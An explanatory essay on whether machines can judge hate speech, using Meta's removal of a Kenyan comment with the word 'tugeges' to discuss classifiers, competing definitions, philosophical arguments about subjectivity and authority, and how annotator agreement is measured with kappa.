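# Can machines judge hate speech? Subjective judgement and the oversight of AI

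## What hate speech classifiers do, and what "subjective" can mean

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sex. Laws, platforms and ordinary readers draw its exact boundary in different places. No large platform can have people read everything its users write. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on one full day of public Twitter posts from September 2022, which came to 375 million tweets. Platforms therefore use classifiers, systems that assign items to categories, usually by computing a score and applying a cut-off. Many people doubt that a machine should do this work, often because they consider hate speech "subjective". The word covers several claims, some of which are much stronger objections to using a machine than others.

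### A disputed word in Kenya

In early 2025 Raila Odinga, a former prime minister of Kenya, was standing for chairperson of the African Union. A Facebook user posted that Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president, was backing Odinga only to win favour among the Luo, Odinga's ethnic group. A second user mocked the post in a comment and dismissed Gachagua's statement as meant for "tugeges", the commenter's word for Gachagua's supporters.

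One reader takes this as an ethnic insult. Gachagua is Kikuyu, and Meta, which owns Facebook, had added the word to its list of slurs in January 2024, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu". This reader may also remember that ethnic hate speech helped to fuel the post-election violence of 2008, which killed 1,200 people. Another reader, who knows the country just as well, hears a jibe at people who vote without thinking. Kenyans had come to use the word for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity, and other Kenyan languages have equivalents. Kenya's commission for social cohesion took a position between these two readings. In June 2024 it warned the public against using the word because it was demeaning, but the commission's lexicon of hate speech does not include it.

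These details come from *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. The Board accepted the political reading.

### How a post becomes a decision

People who never saw the comment had already made most of the choices that led to its removal. They began by writing a rule. Meta's rule defines a slur as a word that inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation against people with a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity.

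Somebody then has to turn the rule into something a computer can apply. The crudest way is a list of banned words. The Kenyan comment was caught this way, by an automated system searching posts in Swahili-speaking markets for slurs that Meta had listed. The more usual way is to train a classifier on posts that human annotators have marked as hateful or not. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each of 540,000 tweets against Twitter's own policy. Where annotators differ, developers commonly take the majority's label and treat it as the ground truth, meaning the label that counts as correct. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then computes a score for each new post, and a high score means roughly that the post resembles the ones annotators called hateful. The score is therefore a prediction about annotators, even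 though such systems are sometimes described as "detecting hate". Labels also become outdated, and in a separate decision, on hateful uses of emojis, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta audit the training data behind its automated systems and keep adding emoji examples.

A developer can now skip much of the labelling by giving a language model the written policy as a prompt and asking it to apply the policy to a post. The model may return a verdict without a score. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, got one verdict per tweet from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

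When a classifier gives each post a score, someone has to choose the cut-off above which the platform acts. Suppose three posts score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.9 the platform acts on one of them, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it acts on all three. Lowering the cut-off catches more hate speech but also more innocent posts. Choosing it therefore requires a value judgement about how many wrongful removals are acceptable to avoid missing one attack, and the training data do not contain that judgement.

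The platform also chooses what happens to posts that score above the cut-off. Meta can set its system to delete a post outright or queue it for a human reviewer. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a version of the queue in which reviewers start with the highest-ranked posts and work down as far as staffing allows. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automation to moderate hateful conduct, but it kept automatic removal running in Kenya because of ethnic tension ahead of the 2027 elections.

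The last step is appeal. After the system deleted the comment and put a strike on its author's account, the author appealed, and a human moderator upheld the removal. The author then appealed to the Oversight Board. When the Board asked about the word in June 2025, Meta reviewed it again, found that people now also aimed it at politicians for their political role, and took it off the list. Meta restored the comment on July 23, five months after the author posted it.

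The moderator's part in this is easy to overlook. A person working from the same list reached the same result as the machine.

### Three definitions of hate speech

The written rule matters so much because there are many possible rules. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans direct attacks on people on the basis of characteristics such as race, religion, caste, disability, sex or sexual orientation. It mostly doesn't cover attacks on concepts and institutions. The more severe tier covers slurs, dehumanising comparisons and accusations of serious crime; the milder tier covers insults and calls for exclusion. One exception allows users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta gives political and religious discourse as a reason. The policy protects age only in combination with another characteristic.

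The legal definition in the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) is narrower. Member states must make it a crime to intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin, or against a member of such a group. Sex, age and sexual orientation are not on the list. A state may choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order, so the crime can differ between member states.

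Researchers often use a broader definition. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) starts from the United Nations' wording, which covers attacks and discriminatory language aimed at people because of who they are, and adds subtle stereotyping. The paper argues that even "women need to be protected" can count, because leaving it unchallenged suggests that it is acceptable to see women as inferior.

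The same sentence can therefore be hate speech under one definition and not under another. During the border clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, a Thai post with the caption "Stop hiring Khmer people" urged people not to support businesses that employ Cambodians. According to Meta's *Post Stating "Stop Hiring Khmer People"* (2026), Meta at first left the post up and removed it only after the Oversight Board raised it. That removal is the only actual ruling in the table below. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

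| Sentence | Meta | Council of the European Union | Cercas Curry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop hiring Khmer people" | Breaks the rule against economic exclusion | A crime only if it amounts to inciting hatred | Counts, as discriminatory language |
| "Women need to be protected" | Matches none of the listed attacks | Sex is not a listed ground | Counts, as a stereotype |
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | An explicit exception allows it | Sexual orientation is not a listed ground | Counts, as an attack on people for who they are |

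Whether a classifier is right about the second sentence depends on which column is meant. Much apparent disagreement about hate speech arises because people are using different definitions, and it goes away once they say which one they mean. Some disagreement remains even then, and this is usually what people mean when they call hate speech subjective.

### Five things people mean by "subjective"

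*The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, an older report from the US think tank New America, shows how loosely people use the word "subjective". It calls moderation "inherently subjective" and then describes different kinds of problems: an image tool can detect a breast but may not be able to tell pornography from breastfeeding, the definition of hate speech is unclear, and annotators bring their own biases. More context would settle what the photograph shows but wouldn't clarify the definition of hate speech.

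People who call hate speech subjective sometimes mean that it depends on minds. Without people there would be no slurs, just as there would be no money or marriages.

Sometimes the complaint is about method, that people settle the matter by opinion or intuition rather than measurement. Participants in experiments on trust in machines understand a "subjective task" in much this way. But many questions that people judge by intuition have exact answers. A traveller who lifts a suitcase and guesses that it is under the weight limit is using intuition, and the airline's scale will show whether she was right.

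Someone who calls hate speech subjective may also mean that people disagree about it. But people also disagree about plain facts, such as which of two towns lies further north, so disagreement alone proves little. Some of it is error. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) examined tweets whose offensiveness annotators had disagreed about, and found that someone had marked "In a singular voice, art across the world.." as offensive. Other disagreements are harder to attribute to carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined posts that some annotators had labelled "hateful" and others merely "offensive". The annotators had also highlighted the words that decided them, and some pairs highlighted identical words but chose different labels. They had apparently read the same thing but applied different thresholds.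 With only three annotators per post, the researchers could not tell whether the thresholds reflected cultural background or personal quirk. People can also agree on borderline cases. In *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), a study of influence operations on social media, three experts labelled deliberately borderline items and were unanimous on 63% of them.

A stronger claim is that the matter has no single correct answer, as with whether coriander tastes good. Even if everyone at a dinner table liked coriander, a new guest who disliked it would not be mistaken.

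Finally, people call a judgement subjective when the judge lacks context. A neighbour who sees a man climbing through a window at night cannot tell whether he is a burglar or an owner who has lost his keys, even though the question has a correct answer. Online posts often lack context in the same way. Sandri and colleagues give the example of a tweet that reads, in full, "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:". The tweet opened a thread, but the annotators never saw the rest of it.

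*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) argues that builders of language systems should treat missing context and the lack of a single answer differently. It calls an input ambiguous when the information needed to interpret it is incomplete. A threat to "take out" a target is ambiguous if the only word for the target can mean either a woman or a female dog, and asking the author what he meant would help. A slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed is also ambiguous until the reader learns who wrote it. The paper calls an input polyphonic when its meaning is clear but several valid perspectives remain. Its example is "I hate boomers", where people can disagree about whether a generation is the kind of group that hate speech can target, and asking the author what he meant would not settle the question.

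### Money depends on minds too

Something can depend on minds and still have a right answer. The philosopher John Searle (2006) explains why in *Social Ontology*. He argues that ordinary talk of objectivity mixes up how things exist with how people can settle statements about them.

Searle calls mountains and molecules ontologically objective because they exist whatever anyone feels about them. He calls pains and itches ontologically subjective because they exist only when somebody experiences them. Statements can be objective or subjective in a different, epistemic sense. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective because it is true or false regardless of anyone's attitude. "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is epistemically subjective because it is a matter of opinion.

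Money is ontologically subjective but epistemically objective. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money; its physics and chemistry are not enough. Yet a person who believes that the bill in his hand is not money is mistaken, and there are facts about who has twenty dollars. Searle concludes that ontological subjectivity does not rule out epistemic objectivity. If it did, he adds, the social sciences would be impossible.

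Whether "tugeges" is an ethnic slur, for example, depends entirely on how Kenyans use and hear it, but Meta could still get it wrong, and the Board found that it had. The word could have met Meta's definition around the 2022 election, but its usage had changed by the time of the comment and it no longer qualified.

The comparison with money has limits. Nearly everyone in a country accepts the same banknotes, and a central bank backs them. The meaning of an insult has no comparable backing, and Kenyans themselves interpreted this one in different ways. Searle's distinction rules out a bad inference, but a separate argument is needed to show that every disputed post has a correct label.

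Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that how offended a reader feels is personal, but whether a statement carries a sexist or racist stereotype is a question about a culture at a given time, and has a true answer within that culture. On this view, an annotator who sees nothing sexist in "women need to be protected" has missed something, perhaps because they lack the relevant experience, and their opinion is not equally valid. Khurana and colleagues see more room for valid disagreement, but they also think that an overt call to exclude a group from society is not open to interpretation.

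The case against treating every label as a matter of taste seems strong, but it is weaker for borderline cases. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe the border of hate speech as fuzzy. They also concede that it is probably not possible to recruit annotators who could recognise every instance, or even to know what such people would be like. A platform gains little from knowing that a correct answer exists if nobody can say who is qualified to give it.

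### Ability, correctness and authority

People arguing about automated moderation tend to conflate three questions: whether a machine can make the judgement, whether there is a correct answer, and who has the right to decide.

The Kenyan comment raises all of them. The system found the word that Meta had set it to find, so in a narrow sense its ability was not at fault, although a system that only matches words cannot tell ethnic abuse from political mockery. The mistake was in the list, which is a matter of correctness. The case also raises the issue of authority, because Meta wrote the list, a state commission had given its own view, and the Oversight Board made the final decision on the comment. The Board can bind Meta on an individual post but can only make recommendations about its wider practice. It approves decisions by majority vote, so they need not reflect the views of all its members.

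Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An electronic line-calling system in tennis may track the ball more accurately than any umpire, but whose call stands still depends on the tournament's rules. Cercas Curry and colleagues similarly distinguish identifying hate from removing it. A gendered slur may be out of place in a public debate but acceptable in an academic study of swearing, and whether a statement is hateful does not depend on whether a given forum should allow it.

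The five senses of "subjective" raise different questions. Doubts about whether a machine can judge hate speech draw on mind-dependence and missing context. If applying a mind-dependent concept takes a mind, no classifier can do it. If the trouble is only missing context, the classifier needs the rest of the thread and some knowledge of the speaker, as a human reviewer would. Everyday distrust of machines comes more from the idea that some judgements rest on intuition. Disagreement is the practical problem for whoever builds the training labels, because they must decide whether a dissenting annotator has made a mistake. The possibility that no single answer exists causes the most difficulty for testing, since a system's accuracy has no plain meaning without a correct answer to compare its output with.

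Who has the authority to define hate speech does not depend on any of the five senses of "subjective". Even if every post had a correct label and a machine found it every time, Kenyans could still ask why a company in California should write the definition.

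## Arguments over whether a machine can apply a contested value concept

Someone who doubts that a machine can judge hate speech may think that the question of whether something is hate speech has no correct answer, that no rule can capture the concept, that judging takes a concern for people that machines lack, or that a machine has no right to judge people, however well it does so. These four doubts rest on different arguments, and different evidence would count against each.

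### No correct answer

Someone who regards hate speech as a matter of opinion can argue like this:

1. A judge can get a question right only if the question has a correct answer.
2. Competent people can disagree about whether a post is hate speech without any of them making a mistake.
3. If they can, the question has no correct answer.
4. So a machine cannot get it right.

In *Disagreements*, Cohnitz and Marques describe the general form of a familiar argument, that if disagreements about a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it.

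*Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) gave the standard definition of a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings and have thought about them, and nothing either could learn ought to change her mind. Kölbel thinks some disputes about taste do involve a mistake. A man who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be wrong about whether she was prettier than another.

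Kölbel then sets out a short proof that faultless disagreement is impossible. Take the claim that the post "I hate boomers" is hate speech, and suppose that Ann believes it and Ben believes the opposite. If the claim holds, Ben believes something untrue. If it does not hold, Ann does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake. Apart from ordinary logic, the proof needs only two assumptions:

- It is true that p if and only if p.
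- It is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true.

Anyone who accepts the proof has to explain why some disagreements still seem blameless. One explanation uses a distinction Crispin Wright draws in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) between a fault in how a person reaches a view and the falsity of the view itself. Ann and Ben may both have reasoned impeccably even though one of them has a false belief. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a position of this kind, arguing that there are moral facts but that people can disagree about them without any fault in how they formed their beliefs. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a fully informed person could follow a flawless method and still reach a false conclusion.

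Another explanation is that Ann and Ben are each describing their own standards and so do not contradict each other. Kölbel objects that this misdescribes how people change their minds. A woman who used to tell a joke and now finds it racist thinks she was wrong about it, not that she was right by her old standards and is right now by her new ones.

Kölbel's solution is to change the assumption about mistakes, so that people are mistaken when they believe something that is untrue *from their own perspective*. A perspective assigns truth or falsity to each proposition. Olivia and Felicity have different perspectives, so both can be right. He does not apply this to every subject. As children learn to speak, they learn that two people can disagree about chocolate ice cream without either being wrong, but that two people who count different numbers of chairs in a room cannot both be right.

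This weakens the argument against machines. If the proof works, one of the two readers is always wrong, and a machine could be right where that reader is wrong. If Kölbel's relativism is right, a machine's verdict can still be true or false from a given perspective, provided somebody specifies whose. The argument works only if people can disagree when there is no truth of any kind to disagree about. The emotivism of the philosopher A. J. Ayer, on which value judgements merely express feelings, comes closest to allowing this, but Ayer concluded that people cannot really dispute about values. Later philosophers in his tradition wanted to allow for such disputes, so they developed a logic for value judgements. Kölbel shows that he can rebuild his proof in that logic without using the word "true".

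People's behaviour also counts against treating hate speech as a matter of taste. Nobody investigates whether sardines are tasty because a friend dislikes them. But when the Oversight Board and Meta disagreed with earlier decisions about "tugeges", they looked into how Kenyans were using the word, which makes sense only if a judgement about hate speech can be wrong.

The best reply to the argument goes further and explains what might make an answer correct. On a response-dependent account, the facts about some property are facts about how suitable judges respond. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives the general form, in which an attribute such as redness or wrongness is the disposition to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions. *Response-Dependence Theories* explains one version of the view, on which red things are those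 that look red in suitable conditions. A similar account of hate speech might hold that a post is hateful if fluent readers who knew the thread, the speaker and the group's situation would, on reflection, take it as an attack on that group. A machine could then be right or wrong about whether a post is hateful. A colorimeter has no experience of colour, yet it can correctly indicate what colour a paint will look to people with normal sight, because its makers built it around measurements of how people match colours. A classifier trained on annotators' labels would be the same general kind of instrument.

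Colour is an easy case because most people see it alike. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) points out that if being valuable means being disposed to produce a certain response in us, it is unclear what to say when some of us respond differently. A defender of the account can narrow the group of suitable judges until its members agree. But if "suitable" just means "able to recognise hate speech", the account is circular, and if it means "typical of the population", the majority's reactions settle what counts as an attack on a minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hate Speech* raises a similar worry about definitions that rely on prevailing social norms, since a minority with little influence on those norms has no say in what counts as hate speech. The typical reader may also be callous. One might then want to say that a post *merits* a response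 that few people give it, and a survey of reactions will not reveal what a post merits.

The reply therefore works, but at a price. It gives the machine a target only after someone has chosen the judges.

The argument would be weaker if readers who disagreed about a post came to agree once they had the same definition, the whole thread and the speaker's identity. Their disagreement would not have been faultless, since at least one of them had lacked something relevant. If they still disagreed, the argument would stand for that post but would not be proven, because one side might be wrong in a way that nobody can detect. The argument fails as an objection to machines in particular, because a human moderator with a rulebook cannot correctly label a post that has no correct label either.

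### No rule that captures the concept

Programmers once had to spell out every step that a computer took, and many people still think of machines as followers of rules. That picture suggests a different argument:

1. A machine can apply a concept only by following a rule in descriptive terms, such as which words a post contains and whom it mentions.
2. No such rule picks out all hate speech and nothing else.
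3. So no machine can reliably apply the concept of hate speech.

Attempts to define hate speech give some support to the claim about rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups definitions by whether they rely on the harm speech does, the ideas it conveys, the kind of words it uses or its effect on people's dignity. A definition based on words excludes "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, but includes a group's own use of a slur it has reclaimed. A definition based on ideas handles both cases better but makes it hard to separate hateful opinions from merely contentious ones. A definition based on an intimidating environment leaves it unclear whether "Only French Nationals should occupy France" counts as hate speech, as it has roughly the same content as the first slogan in a milder tone.

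According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Alexander Brown has concluded that "hate speech" stands for a family of meanings. Each meaning overlaps with some other, but no single element is common to all of them, just as relatives can resemble one another without having one feature that they all share. If Brown is right, a search for the one true definition is futile.

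W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that the proper use of some concepts, such as art and democracy, inevitably involves endless dispute about their proper use. He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game similar to skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, another on swerve or spin. The game has no points or referees, and the title goes to whoever plays *best*. Supporters of the fast bowlers and of the straight bowlers each call their own team the champions, for respectable reasons.

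Gallie listed conditions that such a concept must meet. People must use it to credit some valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, and people must be able to rank its parts in different orders of importance. It must also be open, meaning that new circumstances can unpredictably change what counts as the achievement. Finally, each side must know that others contest its use of the concept and have some appreciation of their criteria.

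Hate speech fits much of Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts. People weigh the words, the speaker's purpose and the harm to the target differently, and they know that others do. But Gallie was describing terms of praise, and "hate speech" is a term of condemnation, so his account has to be extended to cover it. Whether it applies matters in practice because a developer can pick one meaning, state it and build a system for it if "hate speech" is merely ambiguous, but if the concept is essentially contested, picking a meaning also means taking a side in the dispute.

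Gallie anticipated the objection that the teams were simply playing different games. He answered that they contest the same title if they all developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play everyone accepts as the way to play. Something similar may be true of hate speech, since Brown and Sinclair (2023), in *Prototypical Examples of Hate Speech*, find that the ordinary and legal concepts share paradigm examples. People who start from the same examples can still disagree about which features made them hateful.

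John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) gives the most influential reason for thinking that no descriptive rule is enough to apply a value concept. His argument covers value concepts in general, but it is easiest to follow with what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "courageous", which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "hate speech" similarly, as a term that identifies a class of expressions and also condemns them.

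McDowell's opponents thought they could separate such a concept into a factual description and an attitude. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a tribe, the Kumi, who call killing an outsider in the face of danger "gopa" and glory in it. On Gibbard's account, the Kumi first notice a fact about the act and then add an attitude. An observer could therefore learn which acts are gopa without understanding what the Kumi admire about them.

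McDowell denied that this is always possible. *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* (Croom, 2010) defends him with an example about courage. If courage is defined as strength and determination in the face of conflict, a man who resolutely slaps each baby in a room full of crying babies so that he can read fits the definition, but nobody would call him brave. Adding that the determination must be appropriate would make the definition depend on an evaluation. According to McDowell, the acts that people call courageous may have nothing in common that can be stated in neutral terms. If so, an outsider given a long list of examples in neutral language could not tell which new acts count as courageous.

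The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a related conclusion about ordinary words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which a judge cannot decide by logic alone.

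Hart later called this feature of language open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he explains why more detailed rules will not remove it. Rules for interpreting other rules also use general words, which need interpretation themselves. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every combination of facts. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful has not decided whether peace matters more than the pleasure of a child with an electric toy car, so the aim of the rule is unsettled until that question comes up.

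Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller thought even this view gave too much weight to rules. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller insisted that a rule's wording could never settle a case by itself. His counterexample was a working military truck mounted on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whether the ban on vehicles covers it depends on the ban's purpose. A slur in a museum caption raises the same difficulty for a list of banned words.

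The claim that no descriptive rule captures hate speech is plausible, but less secure than its supporters often suggest. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen points out that McDowell argued only that value concepts *might* lack a descriptive pattern, and that nobody seems to have argued directly that they do. Väyrynen also argues that lacking such a pattern is not special to value concepts, since the things people call pains or beliefs may have nothing in common that can be stated without psychological words. Software can recognize chairs in photographs reasonably well even though nobody has written a satisfactory definition of "chair" in terms of shape and material.

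That example also shows that the argument is flawed, because a machine does not need a rule that anyone could write down. Developers train a classifier on examples, and it can learn to separate them by an intricate combination of features that its makers cannot put into words. The argument therefore applies to a list of banned words but not to a trained system, at least until that system has to classify a case unlike its training examples.

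Hart illustrates the difficulty with a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to watch how one behaves. The boy has to work out what to copy, including whether it matters that his father used his left hand or put the hat under the seat. He manages because he knows roughly what adults care about and what churches are for. A classifier trained on posts labelled hateful also has to pick out which features matter. If most of the hateful examples mention a particular group, it may learn to react to the group's name.

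McDowell's outsider is a poor analogy for a modern language model. The outsider has only neutral descriptions, whereas a language model has learned from enormous amounts of human writing in which people call things cruel, defend them, take offence and explain why. It therefore has access to people's evaluations as well as to the facts. In the passages that Croom quotes, McDowell also requires only that the outsider try to make sense of a community's admiration, not share it. An atheist, for example, can predict quite accurately what a devout neighbour will call blasphemous.

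Researchers can test whether a machine can apply a thick concept to new cases, and early results were poor. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues tested whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgements about short scenarios, and described the models' ability as promising but incomplete. One task was to match words such as "honest" and "brave" to actions, for example returning extra change a shop assistant had handed over by mistake. According to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), OpenAI's GPT-3 did only marginally better than chance.

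Models have improved greatly since then, but a high score can be misleading. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, covers studies that gave models a questionnaire on moral reasoning. Scores for principled reasoning dropped substantially when researchers changed the language or the prompt, which suggests that the models had learned what a principled answer looks like without reasoning from principles.

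The argument would therefore be much weaker if a system sorted unfamiliar posts, in new wordings and several languages, as well as competent readers do. Success on posts that resemble the training data would not be enough, because the system might only be copying surface features. Even the stronger result would have a limit. Gallie remarks that a person's proper use of a contested concept in one situation is no sure guide to their next use of it, which may be equally proper. And in a case like Hart's toy car, there is no settled answer for a person or a machine to extend. Someone has to choose one, and a system's prediction of what people would choose does not mean that anyone has chosen it.

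The argument is about following rules mechanically, which human moderators can do too. In the vice Hart calls formalism, a judge fixes on certain features of the plain cases and applies the rule wherever those features appear, whatever the consequences. Meta's software and the moderator who upheld the removal both applied the company's slur list to the Kenyan comment in this way. A moderator who is allowed to consider the rule's purpose can do better.

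### No concern for what is judged

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how seriously people took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that a computer's intelligence, however great, would remain alien to human concerns because a computer does not live a human life. He also distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement.

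The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith has drawn a similar distinction for more recent systems. In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, "reckoning" is the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and he counts deep learning as reckoning along with older, rule-based AI. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts this with judgement, which his university, the University of Toronto, summarises as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith doesn't require the judge to feel outrage, but he does want someone who is committed to getting it right and cares what happens as a result.

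Applied to hate speech, the argument is:

1. To judge that a post is hateful, one must care about the people it affects and about whether the verdict is right.
2. A machine does not care about anything.
3. So a machine does not judge that a post is hateful, even when its output matches the verdict of someone who does.

The obvious reply is that a platform needs correct decisions, whether or not the machine making them cares. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the general point that people can evaluate whether a system is effective and reliable without settling whether it understands language or resembles a human mind. Similarly, a smoke alarm that works protects a family better than a caring neighbour who sleeps through the fire.

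Whether this reply succeeds depends on why concern is supposed to matter. It may matter because it makes people more accurate. A moderator who cares about the people involved may notice that a verdict seems off and look up an unfamiliar word, or ask who wrote the post. If so, the argument is about performance, and evidence can decide it. A system without concern that handled strange and difficult posts as well as conscientious people do would be strong evidence against the argument. Smith was writing about the systems of 2019, so claims about what reckoning can achieve need rechecking as systems change.

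Concern may instead be part of what the word "judgement" means. No test result could then count against the argument, because its defender would call even a perfect record reckoning. But the conclusion would also be less damaging than it sounds, because it would mean only that the machine predicts judgements rather than making them, and a platform might be content with predictions. To show that predictions are not enough, one has to say what is lost when nobody judges, and it can't be accuracy.

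Asking a model about its moral reasoning will not settle the question either. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) had models rank moral values and describe their own ethical reasoning. Their answers were abstract and principled, which psychologists associate with an advanced stage of moral development. The paper treats this as a finding about the models' rhetoric and warns against reading it as evidence of moral personhood. Similarly, a model's ability to write movingly about the harm a slur does would not show that it can judge hate speech.

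The job may prevent human moderators from meeting the standard. A moderator who has a few seconds for each post and must apply the written policy even where it seems wrong to her is doing something close to what Smith calls reckoning. Unlike the software, she *could* care, and might complain to a supervisor about a rule that keeps producing bad results, though how much this helps depends on whether the supervisor listens. So the argument does distinguish people from machines, but in practice the difference protects users only where the platform gives moderators time and discretion.

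### No standing to judge

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum also responded to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing." Weizenbaum argued that this missed the point because there are tasks people ought not to give to computers even if computers could do them.

One way to defend that position is an argument about authority:

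1. To label someone's speech hateful and punish them for it is to exercise authority over them.
2. Only someone who has the right to exercise that authority, and who can answer for using it, may do so.
3. A machine has no such right and cannot answer for anything.
4. So a machine may not make the decision, however accurate it is.

A person who answers for a decision does more than give reasons for it. She can be at fault, owe an apology and lose her position, and the person affected can hold her to what she said. Language models readily produce reasons, but that alone does not make them answerable for a decision. Switching off a faulty classifier may be sensible, but it does not make the classifier answerable either.

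The natural reply is that the machine is only an instrument. A speed camera needs no authority over drivers, because a legislature sets the limit and a public body is responsible for the fine. Similarly, a platform can write the rule, choose the classifier and accept responsibility for what it removes. On this view, the question of standing concerns the platform, and it would be just as pressing if only people moderated its content.

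That works well for plain cases but less well in Hart's penumbra, the debatable area around a rule. A speed camera has nothing left to decide because the legislature has already defined speeding. When a post falls in the penumbra of a hate speech rule, nobody has decided whether the rule covers it. Hart insists that at this point "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", because facts do not come already classified under the law. If a classifier removes the post automatically, its output replaces that decision although no person has considered the question. The platform can accept responsibility afterwards, but that is not the same as having made the decision.

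Some questions about scope call for authority even more clearly. In *The "Who?" Question in the Hate Speech Debate*, Brown (2017) asks on which moral and practical grounds the authorities should decide which groups to protect with laws against inciting hatred, and considers democratic approaches among others. Whether a law or policy should protect people on account of their age is one such question. A model trained on past labels can show how annotators have treated insults to old people, but it doesn't give anyone a vote on whether that treatment was right.

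Measurements of accuracy cannot refute the objection that nobody with standing made the decision, because it applies even if the machine is accurate. The objection has little force if a legitimate body has knowingly settled that type of case in advance, and a named person can reverse the machine's decisions and must explain them. It still applies if the person responsible approves whatever the system proposes, even though a human signed the decision.

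The argument applies only in part to a human moderator with a rulebook. Like the software, a contractor who removes a comment in Kenya for an American company has only the authority, if any, that the company has over the people whose posts she reads. But she can refuse to apply a rule she thinks is wrong, and others can ask her to account for applying it. The moderator who upheld the removal of the Kenyan comment could at least have told Meta that its list was out of date.

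## Why human annotators disagree, and how disagreement is measured

The people who label posts for a classifier often disagree. Whether the amount of disagreement shows how subjective a category is depends on how researchers calculate it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes the expectation behind this link, that annotators will agree reasonably well when a task has a single true answer but not on matters of taste. The paper places hate speech somewhere between the two.

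### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label. It is a poor guide when a category is rare, since two people who answered "not hateful" every time without reading anything would agree perfectly. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

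Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts. Both flag 5 of them as hateful, each flags another 10 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 975. They agree on 980 posts, or 98%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each flagged the same number of posts at random. Each flags 15 posts, or 1.5%, so the probability that both flag a given post is 0.015 × 0.015, or 0.000225, and the probability that neither does is 0.985 × 0.985, or 0.970225. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.97, and kappa is only about 0.32.

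Now suppose hateful posts are common. Both annotators flag 400, each flags another 10 alone, and neither flags 580. They still disagree about 20 posts, but kappa is about 0.96.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5 | 400 |
| Only one flags | 20 | 20 |
| Neither flags | 975 | 580 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 97% | 52% |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.96 |
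| Share of one annotator's flags that the other shares | 33% | 98% |

The last row shows that the low kappa reflects real disagreement. When the category is rare, each annotator flags only a third of the posts the other flags. The 98% agreement hides this because it comes almost entirely from posts that nobody would flag. Real data also show more disagreement on hateful posts. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.50 on posts that the majority called hateful and 0.13 on the rest.

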